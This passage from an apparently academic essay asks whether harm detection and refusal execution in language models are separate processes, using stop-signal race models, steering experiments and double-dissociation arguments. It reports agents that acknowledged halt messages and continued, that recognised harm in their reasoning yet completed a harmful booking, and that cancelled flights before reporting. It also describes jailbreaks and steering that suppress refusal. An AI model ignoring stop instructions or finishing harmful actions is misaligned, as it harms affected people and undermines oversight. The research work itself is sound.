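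The repairs are strong evidence that activations at the start of the answer control refusal, but weaker evidence that the harm signal at the request controls those activations. The models had refused every harmful request in this comparison when it came without a framing, and the three models with available figures had answered most of the harmless counterparts. The plain contrast at the start of the answer is therefore also a contrast between refusing and answering, the same confound that made Arditi's direction hard to interpret. Adding this contrast may have restored a harm signal that then led to refusal, or it may have switched refusal on directly.

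In a related experiment on held-out requests, Chowdhury's group shifted the same activations to undo one part of the framing. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Either a direct push towards refusal or a false harm signal would produce this side effect, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

The most direct evidence for a link between the request and the answer comes from attention heads in Llama. At the start of the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in layer 15 with their outputs when one part of the framing was missing. On 258 held-out requests, the rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points, and replacing random groups of heads did not have this effect. These three heads carry information from earlier in the prompt that affects whether the model complies. But the replacement changes whatever the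 heads convey about the framing, which may not include how harmful the request is.

Further tests did not show which later components the heads acted through. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that they found a pattern and several points of influence, but no mechanism that carries information about harm from the request to the refusal. A more direct test would change only the harm reading at the request, let the model compute the start of the answer as usual, and measure both the transfer score and refusal. If both changed, and blocking attention from the answer back to the request removed the effect, the evidence for the relay would be much stronger.

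## What a race would mean inside a language model

If refusal depends on harm detection, as most of the causal experiments suggest, the two probably don't race each other. Complying and refusing might still race inside a language model, but what that could reveal about harm detection depends on which processes are treated as racing and what counts as time.

### Which processes could be rivals

The winner of a race determines the outcome only if the competing processes would produce different outcomes. In the stop-signal task, one process produces a key press and the other prevents it.

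Harm detection and refusal execution don't compete in this way. If detection finishes first, the model could still comply or refuse, and if execution finishes first, the model refuses. Neither process produces a harmful answer by finishing first, so a race between them can't explain why models sometimes give one.

The arithmetic is different too. If execution has to wait for detection, their durations add up:

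time to refuse = detection time + execution time.

In a race, only the faster runner matters:

time to the outcome = the shorter of the two times.

Suppose harm detection takes 5 units of time and refusal execution takes 12. In sequence they take 17, but if they race, the race ends after 5, when detection finishes. If execution slows by 3 units, the race still ends after 5, because delaying the slower process doesn't affect when the faster one finishes. The sequence then takes 20, because a delay in either step delays the refusal.

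Alternatively, compliance can be one of the two racing processes. The go process is then whatever produces the compliant answer, and the stop process is everything from the arrival of the harmful content to the refusal, including detection and execution. These two processes do compete, because the model either completes the harmful answer or doesn't.

This version matches the race model in psychology, but it can't show that harm detection is separate from refusal execution. It assumes that complying and stopping are independent of each other. Even if the race fitted a language model's behaviour perfectly, detection and execution could be independent, closely linked or a single step. For the argument to work, detection and execution would have to race each other, but only compliance and stopping could plausibly do that.

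### Attention heads with opposite effects

There is decent evidence that compliance and refusal compete. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue whatever text it has. In Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, they switched off individual attention heads and measured how often the jailbreak worked. The jailbreak worked more often without some heads, which they called safety heads, and less often without others, which they called continuation heads.

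They then multiplied the output of selected heads in Llama 2 by five. The table shows how often the jailbreak succeeded on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | No change | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 16% | 92% |

The two kinds of head clearly push the same outcome in opposite directions. That is what one would expect if compliance and stopping were rivals, but it is weaker evidence of a race, because a tug-of-war would give the same results. A tug-of-war depends on how hard each side pulls, and a race on which side finishes first. The defence that Deng's group built from these heads works like a tug-of-war. Before each token, it calculates

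adjusted scores = ordinary scores + α × (scores with safety heads amplified − scores with continuation heads amplified),

where each possible next token has a score and α sets the strength. Nothing in the formula represents a finishing time.

The safety heads also seem to have different functions in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Deng and colleagues used a version of Zhao's test, in which the model has to give an accepting answer if a request is harmful. When they switched off the safety heads, the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 identified fell from 89% to 51.5%, but Qwen 2.5's share stayed at 97.1%. They concluded that these heads mainly serve recognition in Llama 2 and refusal in Qwen 2.5. In a race against compliance, recognition and refusal would both be part of the stop process, so the outcome wouldn't show which one a head contributed to.

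### Ordinary refusal tests resemble go/no-go

The race argument also assumes that refusal is a kind of stopping. In most refusal tests, the model has the whole harmful request before it starts its answer. This is closer to the go/no-go task, where an X means "don't press" from the moment it appears.

*Activity and Connectivity Differences Underlying Inhibitory Control Across the Adult Life Span* combined the two tasks in one brain-scanning session. On 80 trials a black arrow turned red after a delay, and on 40 it was red from the start, which the study describes as equivalent to a stop signal with a delay of zero. An ordinary refusal test also presents its signal from the start, so it can give at most one point on the inhibition function, the one at zero delay.

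The main result of a go/no-go task, as Verbruggen and Logan note, is the probability of responding, which isn't enough to determine a stopping time. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests. If its harmful answers would take 40 to 59 tokens, with every length equally likely, a stop process lasting 41 tokens would produce that rate. So would a stop process lasting 141 tokens if the answers would take 140 to 159, again with every length equally likely.

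Timing the answers to harmless requests wouldn't solve the problem. A psychologist can use go times from trials without a tone because the arrow is the same on both kinds of trial. In a refusal test, the harmful content is part of what the model has to answer, so there is no reason to expect a cake recipe and instructions for a bomb to take the same number of tokens.

Psychologists usually describe the go/no-go task as a test of restraint and the stop-signal task as a test of cancellation. Weber and colleagues report that performance on the two is related, but that the tasks differ in behaviour and involve overlapping but distinct brain areas. They also cite a proposal that people cancel responses in a go/no-go task only if no-go trials are in the minority and the trials follow one another quickly. Under those conditions, responding may become a habit. A language model can't form such a habit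 from harmless requests in separate conversations, because its weights stay the same between them, but it might have formed one during training.

Arditi's experiment also leaves open whether Llama-3 had begun to comply on the trials where it refused. Removing the refusal direction made the model write the defamatory article, which shows only that it could comply.

### Seconds, layers and tokens

A race also needs a measure of time. Seconds are a poor choice because the same computation runs faster on better hardware. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) measured time by the number of reasoning tokens a model had written, a count they could control and reproduce.

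Although later layers build on earlier ones, layers are a poor measure of time in the race, because every token passes through the same number of them (32 in Llama 3.1 8B) whether the model complies or refuses. The model can't respond early, at layer 20 for example, because the software picks a token only after the last layer.

One earlier result resembles an inhibition function measured in layers. Kompella and Mahajan restored refusal in 80% of cases by adding a harm signal to Sarvam-30B at layer 10, but in only 29% by adding it at layer 14. Later signals are also less effective in the stop-signal task. But the signal at layer 14 was probably less effective because fewer layers remained to act on it. The number of remaining layers doesn't depend on how fast a competing process runs, so a fixed deadline would produce the same pattern without a race.

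A more promising measure is the layer at which an outcome becomes readable, because it can vary between requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) measured this layer with questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B received each question in both an open form and a multiple-choice form that required a single-letter reply. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice form, and they often gave the right letter for questions they usually refused in the open form.

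The researchers used a tuned lens to see at which layers each answer formed. A tuned lens is a small trained conversion that turns the activations at any layer into probabilities for the next token. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while refusal of the open questions built up gradually between layers 11 and 25. In Qwen, the letter emerged between layers 22 and 25, and refusal emerged between layers 16 and 35.

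The two curves come from different prompts, so they do not show a fast go process beating a slow stop process. When the model had to choose a letter, the probability of a refusal word stayed near zero at every layer. Refusal never started, which in stop-signal terms looks more like a trigger failure than a lost race.

Epifantsev and colleagues also tested whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal. They switched off the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters, on questions that the model mostly refused in the open form. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, a gain of about a third of what the correct letter lost. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is causal evidence of competition, but the effect is small and refusal did not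 return in Qwen. Probabilities must also sum to one, so weakening one answer always leaves more for the others.

Unlike a key press, an outcome read at an intermediate layer can still change before the output. In Kompella and Mahajan's single-pass test on Sarvam-30B, steering made a refusal word more likely at layer 10 but less likely at the output.

Answer tokens are the closest match to the race model's measure of time. Later computation can't remove a token once it is in the answer, and the number of tokens a model writes before finishing or refusing varies. But the match is imperfect. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* reports that refusal develops across both layers and token positions, and that an early pattern often persists when an attack suppresses the refusal signal at the end. So if the harmful content is in the request, part of the stop process may be over before the first answer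 token.

### The compliance-refusal margin

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, followed the contest between compliance and refusal from one answer token to the next. At each token, they calculated

margin = average score of compliance words − average score of refusal words,

with lists that included words such as "Sure" for compliance and "Sorry" for refusal. They recorded the first token at which the margin fell below zero, meaning that refusal had taken the lead. If this never happened, they treated the crossing time as censored, much as a medical researcher does with the lifespan of a patient who is still alive when a study ends.

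Across 720 answers from four models under three kinds of jailbreak, failed and successful attempts differed clearly within the first five tokens. In 40% of the failed attempts, the margin favoured compliance before the answer began but favoured refusal on average during it. The same reversal occurred in only 7.7% of the successful ones.

The crossing time resembles the finishing time of a stop process, but the model can still comply after the margin crosses into refusal. On one question to Mistral, the margin crossed at token 5 in a failed jailbreak and, briefly, at token 42 in a successful one. The margin also can't provide separate finishing times for the two processes, because it is a single number that falls whether refusal words become more likely or compliance words become less likely.

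The study's results suggest that the outcome develops over several tokens. But the study was observational, and the models had the whole harmful request before they answered, so the results can't show how much later a refusal would come if the harmful content arrived later.

### Where trial-to-trial variation would come from

A person who sees the same arrow and hears the same tone will stop on some trials and fail on others. In the race model, this happens because the finishing times of the two processes vary. A language model may have no such variation. Park and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. The same prompt then gives the same answer every time, so the response rate for that prompt at any delay could only be 0 or 100%. A smooth inhibition function would come from averaging over different prompts.

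To get varied responses to a single prompt, researchers have to let the software choose tokens at random. The probability of choosing each token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how much this changes refusal in seven models. For every prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten answers at a very high temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the answers were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts had at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

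These figures suggest that the variation is concentrated in certain prompts. If every answer to every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, about 57% of prompts would have at least one non-refusal in ten answers. The 8.1% also includes incoherent text, which explains part of the gap. Even so, many prompts would probably show too little variation for a race model to explain.

Sampling also makes independence unlikely. Each randomly chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute everything that follows. If that token is "Sure", a compliant answer becomes more likely and a refusal less likely. The same random event would therefore speed up the go process and slow down the stop process, so their finishing times would tend to be negatively correlated across trials.

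### A true stop-signal test

To test cancellation, researchers would have to reveal the harm after the model has started work on a request that looks harmless. In a hypothetical design, a user asks a model to write a message giving a customer a former colleague's new address, and the software sends the message as soon as the model finishes it. On some trials, the software pauses the model after *d* tokens and inserts a records search result showing that the colleague has a court order against the customer. The model then continues.

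The go process is writing the message, and it finishes when the software sends the message. The stop process runs from the arrival of the search result until the model abandons the message. The stop-signal delay is *d*, measured in answer tokens. Search-result tokens don't count, because the model only reads them, but any reasoning tokens the model writes before it continues do count.

The go process has to end in something irreversible, because a model can do the harm first and object to it afterwards. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Some agents cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem. A stop-signal test would count this as a failed stop, even if the agent apologized afterwards.

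Suppose that without a search result, the model's messages are equally likely to end at any token from 40 to 59. When the search result arrives at token 30, the model still finishes 40% of its messages. The shortest 40% of messages end between tokens 40 and 47, so the stop process must finish at about token 47. Its estimated duration is 47 − 30 = 17 tokens, calculated by the same method that psychologists use for key presses.

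The race model then predicts that if the search result arrives at token 35, the stop process will finish at token 52. Thirteen of the 20 possible message lengths are 52 tokens or shorter, so the language model should finish 65% of its messages. The finished messages should average 46 tokens, compared with 43.5 for a reveal at token 30 and 49.5 with no reveal.

A rate close to 65% would be reasonable support for the premise that the race model describes refusal. An increase from 40% to some other figure would be much weaker support, because a model that has written more of a message might be more likely to finish it for reasons unrelated to a race, such as keeping the text consistent.

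Like an SSRT, the 17 tokens can't be divided into detecting the harm and acting on it. The model might detect the harm after 5 tokens and take another 12 to abandon the message, or detect it after 12 and take another 5. Either way, it would abandon the message equally often at every delay.

A language model would be easier to study than a person in some ways. When it stops, the researcher can see where the message breaks off, much as muscle recordings sometimes show when a person's key press begins to fade. If the stop time is constant, every refusal in the invented example should begin immediately after token 47 when the reveal comes at token 30. Refusals that began anywhere between tokens 40 and 55 would mean that the stop time varies.

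The researcher can also find out how long an interrupted message would have been. She can let the model finish, then go back to token *d*, insert the search result and let it continue from there. A psychologist cannot rerun a trial this way. Wu and colleagues used this procedure in experiments on mathematics and coding. They let each model complete its reasoning, then returned to points between 10% and 90% of the way through and inserted an instruction or new information.

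The finishing time of the losing process might sometimes be visible too. If the model sends the message and objects 6 tokens later, the objection may mark when the stop process would have finished. This would be an advantage, because psychologists never see both finishing times on one trial. However, with random sampling, the uninterrupted message is only one of many that the model could have written, and a model that objects after sending a message may be reacting to having sent it. These measurements also time the stop process as a whole, not the steps inside it.

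### How independence could fail in this test

Context independence would fail if the search result changed how the model writes the messages it finishes. Suppose the result makes the model add a cautious phrase that would make every message 3 tokens longer, while stopping still takes 17 tokens. With a reveal at token 30, messages would now end between tokens 43 and 62 unless stopped, and the model would finish only the 25% that end by token 47. A researcher who used the original lengths would find that 25% of messages end by token 44 and estimate a stop time of 14 tokens, which is 3 tokens too short because she did not account for the added phrase.

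This kind of failure is likely. Wu and colleagues interrupted models 90% of the way through their reasoning and told them to hurry. Some models wrote more tokens than they would have without the interruption, using the extra tokens to reason about the instruction.

A researcher could insert a harmless search result on other trials to check whether an interruption alone changes the length of a message. But then the model has to decide which results matter, as people do in selective stopping, where violations are most common. Weber and colleagues warn that SSRT assumes a single go process and a single stop process, so it doesn't transfer well to tasks with several kinds of rare signal. Leaving out the harmless results wouldn't solve this, because the model would still have to work out what the court order implies.

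She could avoid that decision by telling the model in advance that a certain code word always means "stop". The code word would be much closer to a tone, but it would leave the model no harm to detect, and harm detection is the reason for running the test.

Stochastic independence would fail if stopping tended to be slower on longer messages. Suppose the model writes tersely on half of the trials, finishing between tokens 40 and 49, and needs 12 tokens to stop. On the other half it finishes between tokens 50 and 59 and needs 22 tokens to stop, because it completes a longer sentence before it refuses. With a reveal at token 30, three in ten messages of each kind finish before the model can stop. The 30% point of all message lengths is token 45, so the estimated stopping time is 15 tokens, although the true average is 17. The messages that finish despite the reveal average 46 tokens, less than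 the usual 49.5, so the data would pass the failed-stop check.

Mixing different prompts would have a similar effect, because some requests both call for longer answers and contain harm that takes longer to recognise. Researchers could reduce the problem by sampling many answers to each prompt and analysing each prompt separately. They could also detect the dependence, which can't be seen from the rates alone, by checking where refusals begin, since this would be token 42 on terse trials and token 52 on wordy ones.

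### The nearest published experiments

No published experiment seems to have both varied when a language model receives evidence of harm and estimated how long refusal takes. Several come close to one part of this design.

The interruption experiments varied the delay but didn't involve harm. Wu and colleagues found that new information was generally less effective the later it arrived, with accuracy falling by as much as 60% in the worst cases. This resembles an inhibition function, but lack of time wasn't the only cause. In about 80% of the errors after an update, the model's output cast doubt on the new information and often continued the original reasoning. Adding a short sentence to confirm that the update came from the user solved the problem on the easier mathematics tests. Those failures seem closer to detecting a signal without acting on it than to losing a race.

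In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent agents a message to halt after their first or second command. Some agents running older models acknowledged the message and carried on.

Other experiments include the harm but not the delays. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which neither the instruction nor any single screen is harmful. In one, a colleague wants to book a spa session for Mei. According to one page, the hot tub is 40 °C. According to another, Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The harm becomes apparent only when the agent has seen both pages.

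The open-weight and flagship models that were not built specifically for computer use completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22%. The proprietary models completed the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, though for three of the five configurations this was partly because they left much of the harmless work undone. For one DeepSeek model, the conflict appeared in the written reasoning in more than 80% of the harmful runs, and the agent still confirmed the booking.

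*SEAM* therefore provides evidence that models can detect harm without stopping when the harm emerges partway through a task. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a harmless setting, where small models judged their search results useless but kept searching. It recommends measuring judgement and stopping separately. Neither study can be used to estimate a stopping time, because neither varied the delay.

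The *SEAM* tasks might be the easiest to adapt. The shortest route through each one takes 10 to 12 steps, so researchers could move the page with the decisive fact closer to or further from the final confirmation. This would give them a stop-signal delay measured in steps and let them test whether agents confirm more often when the fact comes late.

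## What a failed separation would show

A stop-signal test on a language model, or a repeat of the steering experiments, could fail to separate harm detection from refusal execution in four quite different ways. None of these results would by itself establish that the two are a single process.

### Four kinds of failure

The race model's assumptions could be false. In the hypothetical test where a search result reveals the harm partway through a message, the race model predicts that the messages the language model finishes despite the reveal will be shorter on average than ordinary ones. If they were longer, that would be good evidence that writing the message and stopping it affect each other or vary together, and the estimated stopping time of 17 tokens would no longer be reliable. But we still would not know how detection and execution are related, because both are part of the stop process.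 Psychologists who found such violations in people did not conclude that noticing a tone and cancelling a movement are the same thing.

Researchers might also be unable to divide the stopping time between detection and refusal. This would happen whether the two are separate steps or a single process, so it would show only a limit of the measurement. Readings from inside the model could suggest a split. For example, if the harm reading rises 5 tokens after the reveal, detection may have taken about 5 tokens. But the reading might rise before later parts of the model can use the harm information, or detection might continue after the rise.

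A third possibility is that the harm and refusal directions coincide at some layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues measured a cosine of only 0.45 between the two directions at layer 12 during the answer, an angle of about 63 degrees. Their description of the directions as collapsing onto a single shared axis at that layer, before separating by layer 27, is therefore too strong. If the directions really did coincide, steering along one would also steer along the other at that layer, which would give some support to a single process. But the overlap might come from the data, since models refuse most of the requests they register as harmful. Researchers also usually read harm and refusal at different tokens, so the same direction could represent harm at one token and a coming refusal at the other.

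Finally, changing one process might change the other. If adding a harm signal makes a model refuse, refusal is not causally independent of harm detection in that model. This is the most informative of the four results, but it is equally consistent with a single process and with a chain in which detection leads to refusal.

The test also needs a control, because a large change to a model's activations can affect refusal for reasons unrelated to harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied models that an attack had stopped from refusing. Replacing an activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful requests restored refusal in nearly every case, but the average for harmless requests worked just as well. Both replacements disrupted the answer the attack had set up, so the recovery was not evidence of a link between harm and refusal.

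### Predictions for four arrangements

To distinguish a chain from a single process, researchers have to intervene in both directions. The table shows what four simple arrangements predict.

| Arrangement | Raise harm detection | Raise refusal | Readings across ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process | Refusal rises | Detection rises | Correlated |
| Chain | Refusal rises | Detection stays the same | Correlated |
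| Separate processes | Refusal stays the same | Detection stays the same | Uncorrelated |
| Shared cause | Refusal stays the same | Detection stays the same | Correlated |

A shared cause could be a phrase in the request that triggers detection and refusal by separate routes. This arrangement differs from separate processes only in the last column, so researchers need to observe the model on ordinary requests as well as intervene on it. A real model could also combine arrangements, such as a chain with a second route to refusal that bypasses harm detection.

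Most published results fit the chain best. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing, in the same models, whether detection and refusal each influence the other. Their harm direction affected both judgement and refusal, while their refusal direction seemed to affect only refusal, though the evidence for that was ambiguous. The steering of Sarvam-30B supports the chain's prediction about raising detection, and the OLMo-3 experiment that removed refusal is consistent with refusal having little influence on detection. The safety-relay experiments are compatible with a chain but provide less direct evidence for one.

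Wu and colleagues' results in Mistral and Qwen also fit the chain. Taken alone, Llama's low refusal rate would better fit separate processes or a shared cause, but its warnings suggest that the harm signal still had some effect.

Some of the evidence that refusal doesn't affect harm detection is weaker than it looks, because later layers and tokens can't change earlier activations. *SafeDepth* describes a system that can skip some of a model's layers to save computation. In one example, a probe at layer 16 had already identified a request for a fake news report as harmful, and whether the model refused depended on whether the system ran layer 21. Running or skipping layer 21 could not have changed the layer 16 reading for the same token. To test whether refusal affects detection, researchers have to change refusal and then measure detection at later layers or tokens, which the change could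 affect.

### When the model reads its own answer

Measuring harm at later tokens creates another difficulty because the model is by then also processing its own words. Chua and colleagues found that a model can register harm while writing a harmful answer even if it didn't register the request as harmful.

The same thing could happen with a refusal. Suppose researchers add a refusal direction and the model writes that it can't help with something so dangerous. The harm reading may then rise at later tokens because the word "dangerous" is now in the text. Raising refusal would appear to raise detection, as the single-process row predicts, but a chain could produce the same result through the written words.

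Researchers can control for this by holding the text fixed. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a reasoning model away from refusal while keeping the reasoning it had written without steering, removing that reasoning, or letting the model write new reasoning under steering. Steering was least effective with the original reasoning and most effective with new reasoning, so the text the model had already written helped maintain its refusals.

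Yang and colleagues studied only one model and did not measure harm detection, but their design would suit the question. Researchers could keep the written text the same in every condition, change only the refusal signal, and see whether the harm reading changes at later tokens.

### A harm signal that could not repair refusal

Kwon's study, published in July 2026, includes an example of a failed intervention. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It refused all of the harmful requests without an attack, but complied with 97 out of 100 under attack. A probe that read the end of the request still identified every harmful request, with no false alarms on ordinary harmless ones. The attack couldn't have changed this reading because it acted only on the answer.

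The model still registered the harm. Kwon tried to repair refusal by adding more of the harm direction at several layers and strengths. The best setting restored refusal for 83% of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% of benign ones.

That is a poor repair, but it doesn't show that harm and refusal are separate, because adding the harm direction changed refusal a great deal. A chain from harm to refusal also predicts the unwanted refusals, since the rest of the model may process a benign request with an added harm signal as harmful. A selective repair needs a signal strong enough to make the model refuse harmful requests but too weak to make it refuse benign ones. When steered, Sarvam-30B came much closer to this, refusing only 4% of harmless requests.

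Where Kwon added the signal also mattered. With the direction, layer and strength held fixed, the model refused 58% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones when the signal was added at every token, compared with 48% and 12% when it was added only at the answer tokens. Kwon's explanation is that adding the signal everywhere changes how the model reads the benign request. Random directions of the same size restored refusal for 14% of harmful requests on average, so some of the 48% probably had nothing to do with harm.

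Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal used a feature separate from harm. The claim was based on a cosine of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in the deep layers. The data included many benign requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, and the model often refused them. The refusal direction therefore partly represented alarming words, which lowered its cosine with the harm direction.

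Kwon compared four groups of 120 requests to separate the influence of harm from that of alarming words. The model refused every harmful request, whether or not it contained alarming words. It refused 59% of the benign requests that sounded dangerous and 8% of the other benign ones. Harm was clearly the stronger influence, although the two benign groups came from different collections and may have differed in other ways.

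### Other reasons an intervention might fail

Suppose that adding a harm signal had made no difference to refusal. Several explanations other than separate processes would still be possible.

The direction might be poor. Kwon's probe gave an average harm score of 0.97 to harmful requests from the collection used to train it, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests with different wording. It had evidently learned something about the phrasing as well as the harm. A direction can also affect the wrong aspect of a refusal, such as its wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that steering Gemma 2 9B on questions about itself raised the rate of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, but the model still refused.

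A single direction may also be too narrow. Kwon calculated the whole difference between the model's average activations when it refused and when it complied under the attack. Adding this difference early in the answer restored refusal for 74% of new harmful requests, while in a related test refusals of benign ones rose only from 12% to 18%. It restored refusal much better than the harm direction did. But because the difference contrasts refusal with compliance, adding it may have triggered refusal directly without affecting harm detection.

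The strength of the steering matters too. In Kwon's answer-only experiments, half the usual strength restored no refusals. One and a half times the usual strength restored refusal for 74% of harmful requests, but refusals of benign requests rose to 28%. At double strength, the model's text broke down. A researcher who tried only the lowest and highest settings could have missed the effect.

Backup components can also hide an effect. Suppose a model has two harm signals, each with a value of 5, and refuses if either is above 3. Removing one leaves the other at 5, so the model still refuses. It complies only when both are removed. A researcher who removed them one at a time would see no change and might place the model in the table's row for separate processes, even though its refusals depend entirely on the harm signals.

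This kind of redundancy seems realistic. Kwon switched off each of the small Qwen model's 336 attention heads in turn, and refusal never fell. Switching off all the attention in one middle layer didn't affect refusal either. Kwon confirmed that the interventions were working by checking that they changed the model's next-token scores. The result could mean that other components take over, or that refusal relies mainly on parts other than attention, which these tests left in place.

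Noisy labels could also explain a failed separation. Yang and colleagues compared two automatic methods with human labels for 50 responses. A list of stock refusal phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. The phrase list didn't mislabel any of the other responses as refusals. If an intervention raised the true refusal rate from 10% to 60%, the rate measured with a phrase list that catches 36% of refusals would rise from about 4% to 22%, an increase of 18 percentage points instead of 50.

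Steering can make this worse if it changes how a model words its refusals, as it did in Gemma. The phrase list might then count more or fewer refusals even though the true rate has not changed. Kwon read some of the responses that the phrase list had not counted as refusals after a partial repair, and most were harmless evasions. The list had therefore understated how often the repair made the model respond safely.

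Small samples can also hide a real effect. If a model refuses about half of the requests in each of two separate groups of 50, the difference between the two refusal rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points in either direction. An experiment of this size could find no difference even if the true effect were large enough to matter to engineers.

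Kwon searched for a separate refusal direction using only 70 harmful requests, of which the model refused 41. The best single direction distinguished refusals from compliance with an AUC of 0.73, and a probe on the whole activation reached about 0.85. The improvement suggests that the decision involves several directions, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.33.

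### Why a successful separation is also limited evidence

The separation would succeed if one intervention made a model much worse at judging whether requests are harmful but barely affected its refusals, while another greatly reduced refusals but barely affected its judgement. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and many have treated it as strong evidence for separate mental components.

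Their examples usually come from patients with brain damage. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes one patient who could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words, and another who could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. A natural explanation is that people have two routes for reading, one that applies pronunciation rules and one that recognises whole words.

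In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) criticized this kind of inference for assuming that each change affects only one process, an assumption they thought most psychologists would reject. They also noted that a single process can produce a double dissociation.

For example, a hypothetical language model's behaviour could depend only on its level of caution. With caution at 10, it would identify and refuse every harmful request. As caution fell, identification would decline gradually, but refusal would stay high until caution dropped below a threshold.

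| Level of caution | Harmful requests identified | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |

Lowering caution to 8 seems mainly to damage detection, and lowering it to 3 seems mainly to damage refusal, but both interventions change the same quantity by different amounts. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact, because the two tasks depend on one resource in different ways.

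Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, which requires the two measures to rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. In the invented model, identification and refusal both rise when caution goes from 3 to 8. If another intervention left the model identifying 60% of harmful requests and refusing 3%, identification would be higher and refusal lower than at a caution level of 3. A single quantity couldn't explain all of these results if more of it always raised both measures. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, use a related method, state-trace analysis, which plots one measure against the other to test whether more than one process is involved.

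Even a reversed association doesn't prove that two processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in *Beyond Existence* in which one process has strength *p* and the other has strength −p². Performance on one task is their sum, p − p². Suppose performance on another task is *p*. As *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, performance on the first task goes from 0.16 to 0.25 and back to 0.16, while performance on the second keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though the strength of the first process completely determines the strength of the second process.

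Kadlec and van Rooij add that two processes can be different even if one determines the other. Likewise, refusal execution could depend entirely on harm detection and still be a different step.

### Double dissociations in neural networks

Artificial neural networks provide especially relevant evidence because researchers know how they are built. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separable components for different kinds of word. Damaging the network could still produce a double dissociation between concrete words, such as names of objects, and abstract words.

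In the network Bullinaria describes, removing connections near the spelling input mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to a set of "clean-up" units, which corrected the network's representation of meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on the clean-up units. Bullinaria thinks the two locations clearly contributed differently to the two kinds of word, so the dispute is mostly about whether to call them modules. He suggests avoiding the term "module".

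Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested a simpler network with two sets of units, one for spelling and one for meaning. They made 100 damaged copies by removing between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the connections among the meaning units mainly affected concrete words.

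These results are harder to explain with Bullinaria's reply, because damage to the same set of connections produced both patterns. However, Malharin and colleagues counted a double dissociation if they found just one damaged network of each kind. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, ordinary variation could produce some of each. Plaut raised a similar concern about studies of single patients. The concern also applies to a language-model experiment that reports only the most striking pair of interventions.

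Contrasting impairments can also come from damage at different stages of one system. In *Commentary on Thomas*, Lupyan describes a network that produces the past tense of verbs. Deleting connections mainly impaired irregular verbs, while a hearing deficit mainly impaired regular ones by making their endings harder to perceive. Similarly, an intervention that obscures the request to a language model and one that disrupts the start of its answer might have opposite effects even if the model does not contain two self-contained modules.

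Dissociations are still useful for ruling out particular models. Chater argues that a double dissociation isn't a general method for finding modules, but that even a single dissociation can be a strong constraint if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. For example, a language model that judges harm correctly but doesn't refuse is evidence against the idea that refusal follows automatically from a correct judgement.

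### The 27-token test

A test of separate stages could use a single task. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate Modifiability, Mental Modules, and the Use of Pure and Composite Measures*, distinguishes task comparison from process decomposition, which divides the process behind one task into parts. The additive-factors method is a form of process decomposition, and researchers could apply it to the hypothetical message test.

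Suppose the model normally takes 17 tokens to stop after the search result arrives. Describing the court order in vague legal language makes the harm harder to spot and adds 6 tokens. Telling the model to finish its current clause before stopping makes refusal slower and adds 4. If detection and execution are separate stages and each change lengthens only one of them, making both changes should add 10 tokens:

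17 + 6 + 4 = 27.

| Invented stopping times | Model may stop at once | Model must finish its clause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm easy to spot | 17 tokens | 21 tokens |
| Harm hard to spot | 23 tokens | 27 tokens if the delays add up |

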